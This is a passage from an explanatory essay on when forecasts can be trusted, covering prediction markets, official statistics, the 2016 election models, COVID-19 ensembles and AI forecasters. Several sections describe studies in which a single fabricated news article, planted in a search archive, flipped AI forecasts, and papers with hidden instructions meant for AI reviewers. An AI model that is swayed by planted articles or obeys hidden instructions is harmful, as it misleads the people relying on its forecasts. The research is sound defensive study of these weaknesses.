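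Traders can do something similar without threats when a contract depends on a market price. In February 2026 Polymarket launched contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the launch, orders for Bitcoin itself surged in the last ten seconds of each window and the price partly fell back straight afterwards. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusual burst of late orders went against it. In about two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million from windows with such bursts, mostly at the expense of small traders.

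Dai and colleagues selected these accounts by their profits, so some of them may have been lucky. But luck would not explain why the late surges largely disappeared after Polymarket began in August to settle the contracts on an average price over the final minute instead of the price at one instant. Outside researchers had exposed the problem, and the press had reported it, two weeks before Polymarket announced the change.

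A contract's price may therefore be a good forecast of how the contract will settle but a poor guide to whether a missile landed. Readers should check who decides how the contract settles, what evidence they use, and whether a bettor could influence that evidence.

### False news and AI forecasters

A manipulator has to risk money to move a market price, but an AI forecaster that searches the web may change its answer because of an article that cost almost nothing to write.

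Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. A single false article on a question moved 56% of forecasts from one side of 50% to the other, while rerunning the system unchanged moved about 12% across. Five false articles moved the average forecast by 13 to 22 points more than neutral articles on the same subject did. Labeling the articles as coming from a major news agency rather than an obscure site made almost no difference. One model's forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%, but Tether did not become insolvent. The models were weak forecasters to begin with, since answering 15% to every question would have beaten all of them.

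Stronger systems are also vulnerable. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) built copies of two systems near the top of ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster and a Grok-based system from xAI, and compared them with an AI that searches only once. For each question, they added one false article to the news archive that the systems searched. The table shows how often forecasts that had disagreed with the article switched to agreeing with it.

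| Subject | Single search | Copy of AIA Forecaster | Copy of Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sport | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |

Some forecasts would have changed sides without the false article. When the single-search system did not find it, about 20% of its share forecasts and 5% of its forecasts on the other subjects still changed sides. The figures for politics and economics are the most worrying because so few of those forecasts would have changed anyway. The two elaborate systems did worse on these subjects because their more thorough searching, normally a strength, led them to the false article in roughly nine runs out of ten. However, the archive held only a few thousand passages, and on the open web a false article about a well-covered event would compete with far more genuine reporting.

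The models could not reliably tell false articles from real ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time, they flagged 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. They questioned the invented event in only 4–6% of their written rationales. The supervisor in the AIA copy, which reviews the separate runs, noted in 29% of cases that the story was thinly sourced, but it seldom changed the forecast. A reader who finds such a remark in a rationale can treat it as a warning. A confident forecast is not evidence that the forecast has not been manipulated, because the models stayed just as confident when two false articles contradicted each other.

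Slanted material is already common online. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots had repeated claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Other researchers later found a rate of about 5%, mostly on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. If they are right, the risk is greatest for obscure questions, where an AI forecast may also be the only one available.

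A web page can also contain instructions meant for an AI, in text hidden from human visitors. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. OpenAI said later that year that this kind of attack was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The risk of encountering such text grows with each page a system reads, and the AI forecast about colds cited 212 sources.

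### The company behind the forecast

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people can ask an AI forecaster a loosely worded question because, unlike traders in a market, it isn't after their money. That is fair for the software, but FutureSearch and Preseen, whose systems he tried, also trade, and founders told him the companies had made large profits. A firm that holds a position gains if its customers believe a forecast that moves the price in its favor. It can also trade on a forecast before selling it. There is no sign that either company has misled customers for this reason, but a customer can reasonably ask whether a firm bets on the questions she brings to it.

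An owner can also slant a system without trading. In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were absurd. They probably would not have noticed a change that added 5 percentage points to every forecast favourable to the owner's business.

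### Pressure on official bodies

Governments have an interest in what official statistics show, and a government that controlled them could make its own forecasts appear correct. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose figures are used to resolve forecasts of jobs and inflation, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump said, without evidence, that the agency had rigged the figures, and fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The career staff who compile the figures do not seem to have given in, since their next report was weaker still, with 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss in June.

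Later that month the White House fired Susan Monarez, the director of the CDC. She told senators that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which Kennedy disputed. Officials would find it harder to manipulate the CDC's flu forecast, because it combines the published forecasts of dozens of outside teams and anyone can repeat the calculation. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building repairs. He called this a pretext for punishing the Fed's decisions on interest rates. A president who wants lower rates would also like a lower inflation forecast. The Fed keeps its staff's forecasts secret for about five years, so the public could not check until then whether anyone had skewed them.

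Most distortion in official forecasts probably has more ordinary causes. An official who changes a forecast sharply looks as if she was wrong last month, so she may spread the change over several reports. The economist William Nordhaus pointed out in 1987 that if forecasters used all their information at once, nobody could predict their next revision from their last, and he found that revisions tended to continue in the same direction. Suppose an agency has evidence for moving from 40% to 60% but raises its forecast by only 5 points a month. A reader who sees 45%, 50% and 55% has reason to suspect that the agency already believes something higher. The El Niño forecast does not show this pattern, since it fell from 83% to 60% in a single month.

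Forecasters outside government have career incentives too. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found in 2008 that the Weather Channel exaggerated small chances of rain, presumably because viewers mind getting wet more than carrying an umbrella. Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that growth forecasts by governments in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and that the bias was larger for forecasts further ahead. Steady biases like these are fairly easy to correct once measured.

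### Why a good record does not rule out one distortion

Scoring catches steady bias quickly. Suppose a forecaster adds 10 points to every probability on questions where the real chance is about even. After roughly 100 unrelated questions, the average gap between her forecasts and the outcomes will be two standard errors from zero. She will lose customers, so she has good reason to avoid this.

You can't detect a forecaster who distorts only one question out of 500 from her average score. If her honest forecast is 50% and she publishes 80%, her expected Brier score on that question rises by 0.09, which raises her average over all 500 by 0.00018. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, the standard error of that average is nearly 40 times as large. If the event happens, as it will half the time, the false forecast will improve her record.

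Zhang and Stadie found the same problem with planted news. The false articles hardly changed the systems' average accuracy, because the attacker's preferred answer was sometimes right. A user who checked only the scores would not have known that the attacker was choosing many of the forecasts.

Forecasters have the most reason to cheat when a lot depends on one forecast. If a firm could make $2 million from a single false forecast but would lose a reputation worth $10 million if caught, cheating is profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. A firm with a long record has more to lose, but the public should still look hardest at the forecasts that matter most, such as those on a war or a close election, even from a source that has earned its trust on hundreds of ordinary questions.

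### Warning signs

A price jump without news is a reason to wait before relying on the forecast, if the decision allows it. In a busy market, the effect of manipulation tends to fade within hours, and if an insider caused the jump, the news usually follows. Comparing prices on another exchange with the same question is quicker, since a price that has moved on only one exchange may reflect one person's money.

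Thin trading makes any price less trustworthy, but the total amount traded is a poor measure of how thin trading is, because people can trade with themselves. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that such trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years. The list of open offers, which most exchanges display, is more useful because it shows how much money would move the price by 5 points. If $500 is enough, the price reflects little more than the last trader's opinion.

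A reader can check an AI forecast by finding the most important fact in its rationale and seeing whether two outlets reported it independently or one copied the other. She can then ask for a new forecast that leaves the fact out. If the probability drops from 70% to 30%, the original forecast was only as reliable as that one report.

A number can also move because the forecaster changed the method. When a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025, the bureau filled some of the gaps by carrying older figures forward. It disclosed this, so economists could warn that the next inflation figure looked lower than it should. A company selling AI forecasts can replace its model without telling anyone, and the track record on its website would then come from a model its customers no longer use.

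## When large aggregates were wrong together

Large aggregates can also go badly wrong without tampering. Every major forecast of the 2016 US presidential election made Hillary Clinton the favourite, and most of them drew on hundreds of polls, but Donald Trump won.

### The 2016 election models

The forecasters largely agreed about what the polls showed in 2016, but not about Clinton's chances of winning. Quanta Magazine (2016) noted on election day that the two models furthest apart on her chances both had her about 3 points ahead nationally. Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium gave her a 99% chance, while Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight gave her 71%. The *New York Times* model and the betting sites were at about 85%. Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016) reports that the site's own model gave her 88%. Reuters was at 90%, according to Quartz, and HuffPost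 (2016) was at 98%.

Averaging hundreds of polls cancels most of the errors from unlucky samples, but it doesn't cancel a mistake that every pollster makes. Forecasters could estimate the sampling errors from the polls themselves, but they had to guess how large the shared error might be.

Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, showed two days before the vote how much depended on that guess. He had calculated that the race would be a toss-up if all the polls were off by 2.6 points in Clinton's favour, so she would lose only if the shared error was larger. To get a probability, he assumed a typical size for the shared error and a bell-shaped curve with thick tails, which makes large errors more likely. The table applies his curve to the 2.6-point lead.

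| Assumed typical shared error | Clinton's chance | Published forecast closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% | Princeton |
| 1.1 points | 95% | Wang's more cautious alternative |
| 2 points | 86% | *New York Times*, betting sites |
| 4 points | 72% | FiveThirtyEight |

The other forecasters used different methods, so the last column is only a rough match. But Wang later estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty was about four points, and at that value his curve gives almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Changing only the assumed uncertainty is enough to produce the whole range from 71% to 99%.

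Wang based his figure on the previous six presidential elections, in which he put the average miss at 0.6 points. Six elections are too few, because even if polls missed by four points or more in one election out of ten, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no such miss in six. He wrote that he could find no precedent for a 5-point error across the states against the front-runner. Votamatic reports that Trump then beat its polling averages by 5 points on average across all the states. In his post-mortem, on the Princeton Election Consortium page *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls*, Wang traces the mistake to July, when he set the figure and thought it was a minor detail.

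Shared error also makes several upsets more likely to happen together. Chance's *Epic Fail?* lists FiveThirtyEight's final chances for Trump in the three states whose results shocked people most: 21.1% in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If polling errors in the three states were unrelated, he would win all three 0.8% of the time. If the errors were perfectly correlated, he would win all three whenever he won Wisconsin, or 16.5% of the time.

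Very confident forecasts are especially vulnerable to shared errors. *The Devil in the Polling Data* (Quanta Magazine, 2016) calculates how a shared error of four points would change two models' forecasts for a hypothetical state much like Michigan. One falls from 70% to 47% and the other from 99% to 37%.

*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023), a report by a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found that the national polls had done well. They showed Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. The state polls did badly, partly because many pollsters did not correct for having interviewed too many college graduates, who leaned towards Clinton. There was also a late shift to Trump. About 13% of Wisconsin's voters decided in the final week, and they favoured him by nearly 30 points.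 If they would otherwise have split evenly, that alone moved the margin by almost four points. Votamatic tested whether the two firms that had supplied 29% of its polls were responsible for its error, but removing them hardly changed the forecast.

Several warnings were visible beforehand. Polling averages showed a lead of three points or less in eight states, which together had 107 electoral votes. One set of final polling averages had Clinton winning by 272 electoral votes to 266, so a single state could have reversed the result. As many as 12% of voters had not committed to either main candidate. The polls for Britain's Brexit referendum had missed by about four points that June. Forecasters reading the same polls gave Clinton anything from a 71% to a 99% chance of winning, so their estimates depended heavily on something other than the polls. Silver had publicly called the very high estimates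 "not defensible".

Polls that share an error will still be consistent with each other. HuffPost's forecaster described trusting the polls because they so consistently showed Clinton ahead in the states she needed, and conceded afterwards that Silver had been right about the risk of a shared error.

FiveThirtyEight's forecast scored 0.51 on the Brier scale, HuffPost's 0.96 and Princeton's 0.98. One result is usually weak evidence about who forecasts better, but when an event happens that one forecaster gave 29% and another gave 1%, it favours the first by 29 to 1. Counting correct states would have hidden this difference, because BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* found that Princeton's Sam Wang called more states correctly than anyone else it examined. Consulting more forecasts would not have helped much either, because the six forecasts gave Clinton an average chance of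 about 89%.

Insiders did no better. Votamatic cites reports that neither campaign nor the Republican National Committee expected the result, and that Trump's own analysts gave him at best a 30% chance. Some political scientists' models, which used economic growth and the time a party had held the White House instead of polls, pointed to a close race or a Trump win. Alan Abramowitz, who built one of these models, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2016) that he had disowned its modest Republican lean because Trump was not a mainstream candidate running a competent campaign. The model predicted the popular vote, which Clinton won, so that lean was wrong. Still, it was one of the few sources that did not depend on the state polls, and Abramowitz dropped it when it differed from the consensus.

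The overconfidence affected Wang's advice to his readers. He told them that the presidency was basically settled whether Clinton's chance was 91% or 99%, and that activists should work on Senate and House races instead. He has since argued for publishing margins instead of probabilities, such as a lead of two points, plus or minus two. A reader who sees only a probability can look up the lead in the polls and compare it with the size of past polling errors.

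### COVID-19 cases at turning points

The CDC's COVID-19 ensemble came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers set up in April 2020. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), some of whom ran the Hub, compared the ensemble with a baseline that projected the latest week's numbers forward with wide margins for error. The ensemble's forecasts of deaths scored 33% better than the baseline one week ahead and 47% better four weeks ahead. On average, it also beat the baseline on cases and hospital admissions.

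But the case forecasts failed when people most needed them. The true number of cases should fall outside a forecast's 95% range one time in twenty. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues examined 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* and found that the true number fell outside the range more than half the time as cases climbed in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts missed that often.

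Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by some weeks, while cases have no such reliable early signal. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period. Most teams forecast too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling, and forecasts of further increases were most common at the peak. The teams seem largely to have extended the recent trend, and an average of such forecasts will also miss the trend's end.

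A good average can hide this. Suppose a forecaster's 95% ranges contain the true number 97% of the time in 40 quiet weeks and 45% of the time in 12 weeks of rapid change. Over the whole year, the ranges contain the true number 85% of the time, which looks like mild overconfidence. But a hospital manager needs extra beds in the 12 weeks of rapid change, when the ranges miss more than half the time.

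Reich and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to judge forecasters only on the weeks that surprised them, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised. But they point out that the ensemble had failed for several weeks in a row in more than one wave. Under their informal rule, a forecast was unfit to publish if its 95% ranges had ever contained fewer than half the true numbers for more than three consecutive weeks. In September 2021 the Hub therefore removed case forecasts beyond one week and hospital forecasts beyond 14 days from its official ensemble. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December. In the last set it posted, the true numbers fell outside the 95% range in most places at every horizon.

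A reader could not have done much better by choosing a single team. Only seven of 22 beat the baseline on state-level cases. One, called LNQ-ens1, was more reliable than the ensemble, but it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave peaked. Another predicted several upswings fairly well but badly overshot the peaks. The official bodies did have one advantage, since they could stop publishing. An AI forecaster will normally give a number to anyone who asks, even in a week when nobody can forecast well.

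### Seeing other people's estimates

The pollsters and the COVID-19 teams shared data and methods, but people can also become less independent by seeing one another's answers. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. On two questions they saw none of the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers. The students earned money for getting close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with one another.

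When students could see others' answers, their estimates converged, but the group's central estimate did not get clearly closer to the truth. The truth also moved about one place further from the middle in a sorted list of the group's 12 answers, so an outsider relying on the group's range would have been more likely to miss it. The students nevertheless grew more confident.

Each student still gained by copying a little from the others. The error of an average depends on both its members' errors and their spread, so if the spread shrank while the average did no worse, the typical member must have moved closer to the truth. But people outside the group were misled if they took 12 similar answers as 12 independent signs that the answer was right.

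The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Most people guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. For the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, the median first guess was 4,000, the mean was 135,051 and the truth was 9,272. Seeing a mean that was too high led people with low guesses to raise them towards the truth.

In later experiments, Becker and Brackbill found that social influence reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, a summary of the same work, reports that estimates got worse in centralised networks. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people,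 including the one in Zurich, and concluded that neither kind of network is always better. When first guesses include a few enormous ones, as with the assaults, it can help if some members have more influence than others, because a plain average gives the extreme guesses too much weight. When the guesses are spread more evenly, equal influence works better.

This research covered only estimates of quantities, not probabilities. A probability cannot be fifteen times too high when the right answer is 60%, so forecasts of yes-or-no events probably resemble the evenly spread case more often, which makes a few influential voices more likely to do harm.

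*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reports that seeing other people's votes helps a group if its members have already voted independently, but harms it if they have not. A forecasting website could therefore ask for each member's estimate before showing the crowd's. Readers can also write down their own estimate before looking up anyone else's.

### Forecasts of AI progress

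Todd found that superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated recent AI progress, superforecasters by more. A survey from spring 2026 shows that such forecasts can quickly become outdated. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an increase of about five-sixths of what the median expert had expected for the rest of the year.

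The experts' median date for 8-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes slightly more than one doubling, as does going from 3.4 to 8, but the experts expected the first increase to take about eight months and the second more than three years. The two medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals held both views, but as a group they predicted a sharp slowdown. The pollsters had wrongly assumed that their errors would stay as small as before, whereas forecasters of AI progress seem to have wrongly assumed that a trend would soon weaken.

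Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about 2025. Those who followed AI closely did better. The organisers recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
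| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

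The median was almost exact on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, though the OSWorld forecast looks less accurate since Epoch AI corrected the final score upwards from 66.3%. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench. Many respondents shared the reasonable but mistaken view that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill.

The revenue miss was larger, partly because the questionnaire gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from actual growth of about 4.8 times, faster than even this enthusiastic group expected.

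The two groups answered different questions, so these results don't prove that enthusiasts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Enthusiasts weren't always too cautious either, since they overestimated both SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. They had mostly extended the existing trend on each benchmark. This method works only while the trend holds, and revenue grew faster than its earlier trend.

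### Which of these faults AI aggregates share

In most of these aggregates, the members relied on the same information, and the forecasts failed when events departed from the pattern in that information. The forecast ranges were also too narrow because they reflected disagreement among members but not errors the members might share. Asking the experts or institutions of the day would clearly have helped only with AI progress, and even there the experts predicted slower progress than occurred.

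AI aggregates also depend on common information. Their errors are so closely correlated that several models may amount to fewer than two independent opinions, and they search much of the same news. All six models in the World Cup study predicted too few draws, partly because of the question format. Comparing their forecasts beforehand would have shown agreement that draws would be rare.

The clearest documented failure from 2026 involved a break with the past. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem after the top AI forecasters had put the chance at 5%. One such miss proves little, but it fits the longer record of underestimating AI progress. The top human forecasters also gave 5%, so comparing the AI forecasts with theirs would only have made a reader more confident in the same mistake.

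AI aggregates may also be especially prone to giving ranges that are too narrow. If someone runs one model ten times and every answer falls between 78% and 82%, the narrow spread shows that the model is consistent but doesn't reveal an error that all ten runs share. Many builders then apply a statistical correction, which can make matters worse. If it turns 80% into 94% and the event does not happen, the Brier score rises from 0.64 to 0.88. Developers fit the correction to past questions, so it is most likely to be wrong when new questions differ from those.

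Nobody seems to have documented a public failure by an AI aggregate as large as the 2016 election models' failure. However, Metaculus has compared bots with its Pros only since July 2024, and few people relied on AI forecasts before then. A good average record can also include repeated failures, as the COVID-19 ensemble's did with its case forecasts over a year and a half.

Benchmark organisers could test for this by scoring forecasts separately for unstable periods. They should define those periods by conditions that anyone can see in advance, such as elections with polls within three points or weeks when infections have already started to climb. Selecting questions because their answers were surprising would penalise even a perfect forecaster. If an AI forecaster stayed accurate under those conditions, that would be a much better reason to trust it in a crisis than its average score.

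## What to believe when the AI forecast and the experts disagree

Suppose an AI forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, an agency gives it 10%, and the reader has used the cost-loss rule to confirm that she would act differently on each. She can first check that both numbers answer the same question, then look for a fact that one source has and the other lacks, and then compare their records on similar questions. If the forecasts still differ, she can combine them. Combining comes last because an average of forecasts for two different events isn't a forecast of either, and because a single fact can make one of the numbers worthless.

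In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, asked 568 of their colleagues how likely six threats to it were. The group's report, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), compares their answers with forecasts from the Metaculus crowd and three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The political scientists and the Metaculus crowd disagreed with the AI forecasters on one question, which asked whether two or more losing major-party candidates for governor or US senator, in competitive races, would refuse to concede.

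| Source | Date of forecast | After the 2026 elections | In 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists, corrected for pessimism | 10–27 July | 14% | not asked |
| Metaculus crowd | 11 August | 17% | 27% |
| Preseen | July | 26% | 23% |
| FutureSearch | July | 37% | 55% |
| Mantic | 16 June | 42% | 48% |

### Whether the numbers answer the same question

Bright Line Watch gave the political scientists the exact wording and fine print of the Metaculus question, so the five forecasts for 2026 describe the same event. Forecasts that a reader collects from different websites seldom match this closely. Even when the wording is identical, the years may differ, as in the last column of the table. A reader who compared FutureSearch's 55% with the crowd's 17% would see a gap of 38 points, when the real gap is 20.

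The forecasts also have different dates, which Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists for each source. Mantic's forecast is dated eight weeks before the crowd's, so news in between might explain some of the gap. But the July forecasts from the political scientists, Preseen and FutureSearch still ranged from 14% to 37%.

A question can also ask whether something will be attempted when the reader cares whether it will succeed. The political scientists thought it about as likely as not that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent of the president in 2027–28. Bright Line Watch then asked them to assume that it had. On that assumption, they gave a 79% chance that prosecutors would file charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030, which implies an overall chance of conviction between 3%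 and 4%. Someone who read only the first forecast could easily overestimate the chance of a conviction. The later forecasts need care too, because Bright Line Watch suspects that some people and AI systems did not really assume the announcement had happened, and FutureSearch's system plainly failed to do so in one of its rationales.

### A fact that one side lacks

The crowd and the AI forecasters disagreed most about events that had already happened. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive post in 2025–26. The crowd gave this 7%, while Preseen gave it 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral who had led the Navy Reserve, had already filed to run for the House of Representatives in January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty. Another question was whether a government department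 would award a firm a benefit worth $100 million after a related payment of $1 million to a group linked to the president. The crowd gave this 13%, while Preseen gave it 97% and FutureSearch 92%. FutureSearch cited a no-bid contract from the Department of Homeland Security to GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a political committee supporting Trump. Metaculus resolved both questions as yes.

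The crowd probably missed these events because few people were looking. The Metaculus page for *3 senate or governor races hold no debates in these years* lists related questions that each had about ninety forecasters, who could choose among 39 questions in the tournament. An AI system can search for qualifying events on every question each time it makes a forecast.

But the AI systems also counted events that didn't qualify, or that nobody could rule on. They cited past mergers, such as Capital One's purchase of Discover, as evidence that one question should already have resolved as yes. Metaculus looked into it and annulled the question, because the criteria misdescribed what the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in mergers and depended on information that is not public. On four more questions, Preseen or FutureSearch gave a high probability based on past events, and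 Bright Line Watch did not find the evidence strong enough to recommend a resolution:

| Event in 2025–26 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% |
| The Justice Department announces a case against a high-profile opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% |
| The administration alters or delays a major economic indicator | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% |
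| The executive tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% |

Any of the four could still happen before the end of the year. If no state loses its law by then, Preseen's 98% forecast will score 0.96, and that one mistake will outweigh the 0.86 it gained over the crowd by finding Lacore.

A near-certain AI forecast for something the crowd thinks improbable is therefore often a claim that the event has already occurred. The reader can find the claimed event in the rationale and compare it with the resolution criteria, which takes minutes and no expertise in forecasting. She may conclude that each number is reasonable for a different reading of the question. In the forecasts about economic indicators, for example, one issue was whether a delay caused by a government shutdown counts. She should also check whether the rationale omits relevant evidence, since evidence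 that the system lacked is one of Lange's four conditions. Mantic's rationale for its 24% forecast on the military question, for example, did not discuss Lacore's candidacy.

In the survey, the correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for the 26 questions about 2025–26, but 0.88 for the 38 questions about 2027–28, most of which were on the same kinds of event. Disputes about past events also explain this difference, because people can't yet disagree about whether an event in 2027–28 counts.

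Part of the difference also arises because the later set includes events that had already occurred in 2025–26, such as mass pardons for the president's allies. Both the crowd and the AIs thought most of these likely to happen again, which raises the correlation. Without these easy questions it was 0.65, which is the fairer figure to compare with 0.30. Even when the correlation is high, forecasts can differ widely on single questions. On whether the president's net worth would reach four times its earlier level, the crowd gave 66% for 2027–28 and the three AIs gave 14–31%.

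### Comparing records and correcting a known bias

When no missing fact explains the disagreement, the reader can compare the sources' records on similar questions. For example, after the 2020 election, the University of Rochester reported that political scientists in an earlier Bright Line Watch survey had generally overestimated the chance of events they considered somewhat or not very likely, none of which had happened.

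Bright Line Watch corrects for this by fitting a smooth curve to the median expert forecasts for past events and whether each event happened. The curve shows how often events at each median occurred. As a hypothetical example, if experts had given about 30% to forty past events and six of them had happened, the curve would turn a new forecast of 30% into roughly 15%. The published 14% for candidates refusing to concede was corrected this way, and the raw median was higher.

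The method resembles the correction that AI developers apply to their own systems, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the bias won't change. If American politics became much worse, the experts' pessimistic forecasts might become accurate, and the curve would still lower them. The method also can't make experts better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, because a steadily rising curve keeps their forecasts in the same order. Finally, it requires past outcomes. Experts gave a 27% chance that a candidate who refused to concede would keep the winner out of office until at least the end of January. Bright Line Watch thinks this is probably too high, but it has no earlier forecasts of the same type from which to calculate a correction.

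The AI forecasters' records come mainly from the Metaculus Cup. All three were in the top ten of the summer 2026 cup on 19 August, but a ranking based on about fifty questions on many subjects is weak evidence of how well an AI forecasts breaches of political norms. The event's past frequency provides only a little more evidence. Metaculus lists the concession question as having resolved no for both 2021–22 and 2023–24, but even if the true chance of a yes were 37% each time, there would be a 40% chance of getting no twice.

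The experts and the crowd can also disagree with each other. The Metaculus crowd gave a 45% chance that an official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–28, while the corrected experts and the AIs all gave between 11% and 24%. Among the larger gaps for 2025–26 that did not depend on how forecasters interpreted past events, the AIs were higher than the crowd on two questions and lower on two.

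### Weighting by past loss

Goldman recommended that novices use experts' track records but gave no procedure for doing so. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, takes one from machine learning. The novice averages the experts' forecasts instead of choosing between them, giving less weight to experts who have done worse so far.

In the version Herrmann presents most fully, a source's weight is e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss on past questions and η (eta) is a learning rate that she chooses. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights makes them add up to 1. If she measures loss with the Brier score, L is the sum of the source's scores on those questions.

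If the AI forecaster and the agency have both forecast the same 100 questions, and the AI's scores add up to 12 and the agency's to 16, then a learning rate of 0.5 gives the AI a weight of e^(−6) and the agency e^(−8). The AI's weight is 7.4 times the agency's, so its share of the total is 0.88 and the agency's is 0.12. If the AI now forecasts 30% and the agency 10%, the combined forecast is 0.88 × 30 + 0.12 × 10, or about 28%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the AI's share is 0.60 and the combined forecast is 22%.

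| AI's lead in total loss | AI's weight at rate 0.5 | Combined forecast | AI's weight at rate 0.1 | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 22% | 0.52 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 28% | 0.60 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 30% | 0.73 | 25% |

The rule starts as a plain average, but because the weights depend on total loss, a steady advantage counts for more as the record grows. If the AI kept its lead of 0.04 per question for another 150 questions, its total lead would be 10, and at the higher rate the reader would in effect adopt its forecast unchanged, which is close to preemption.

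The main attraction of such methods is a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. With a suitable learning rate, the reader's average loss will exceed that of the best source in her pool by at most an amount proportional to √(ln M / T), where M is the number of sources and T is the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of questions halves this bound.

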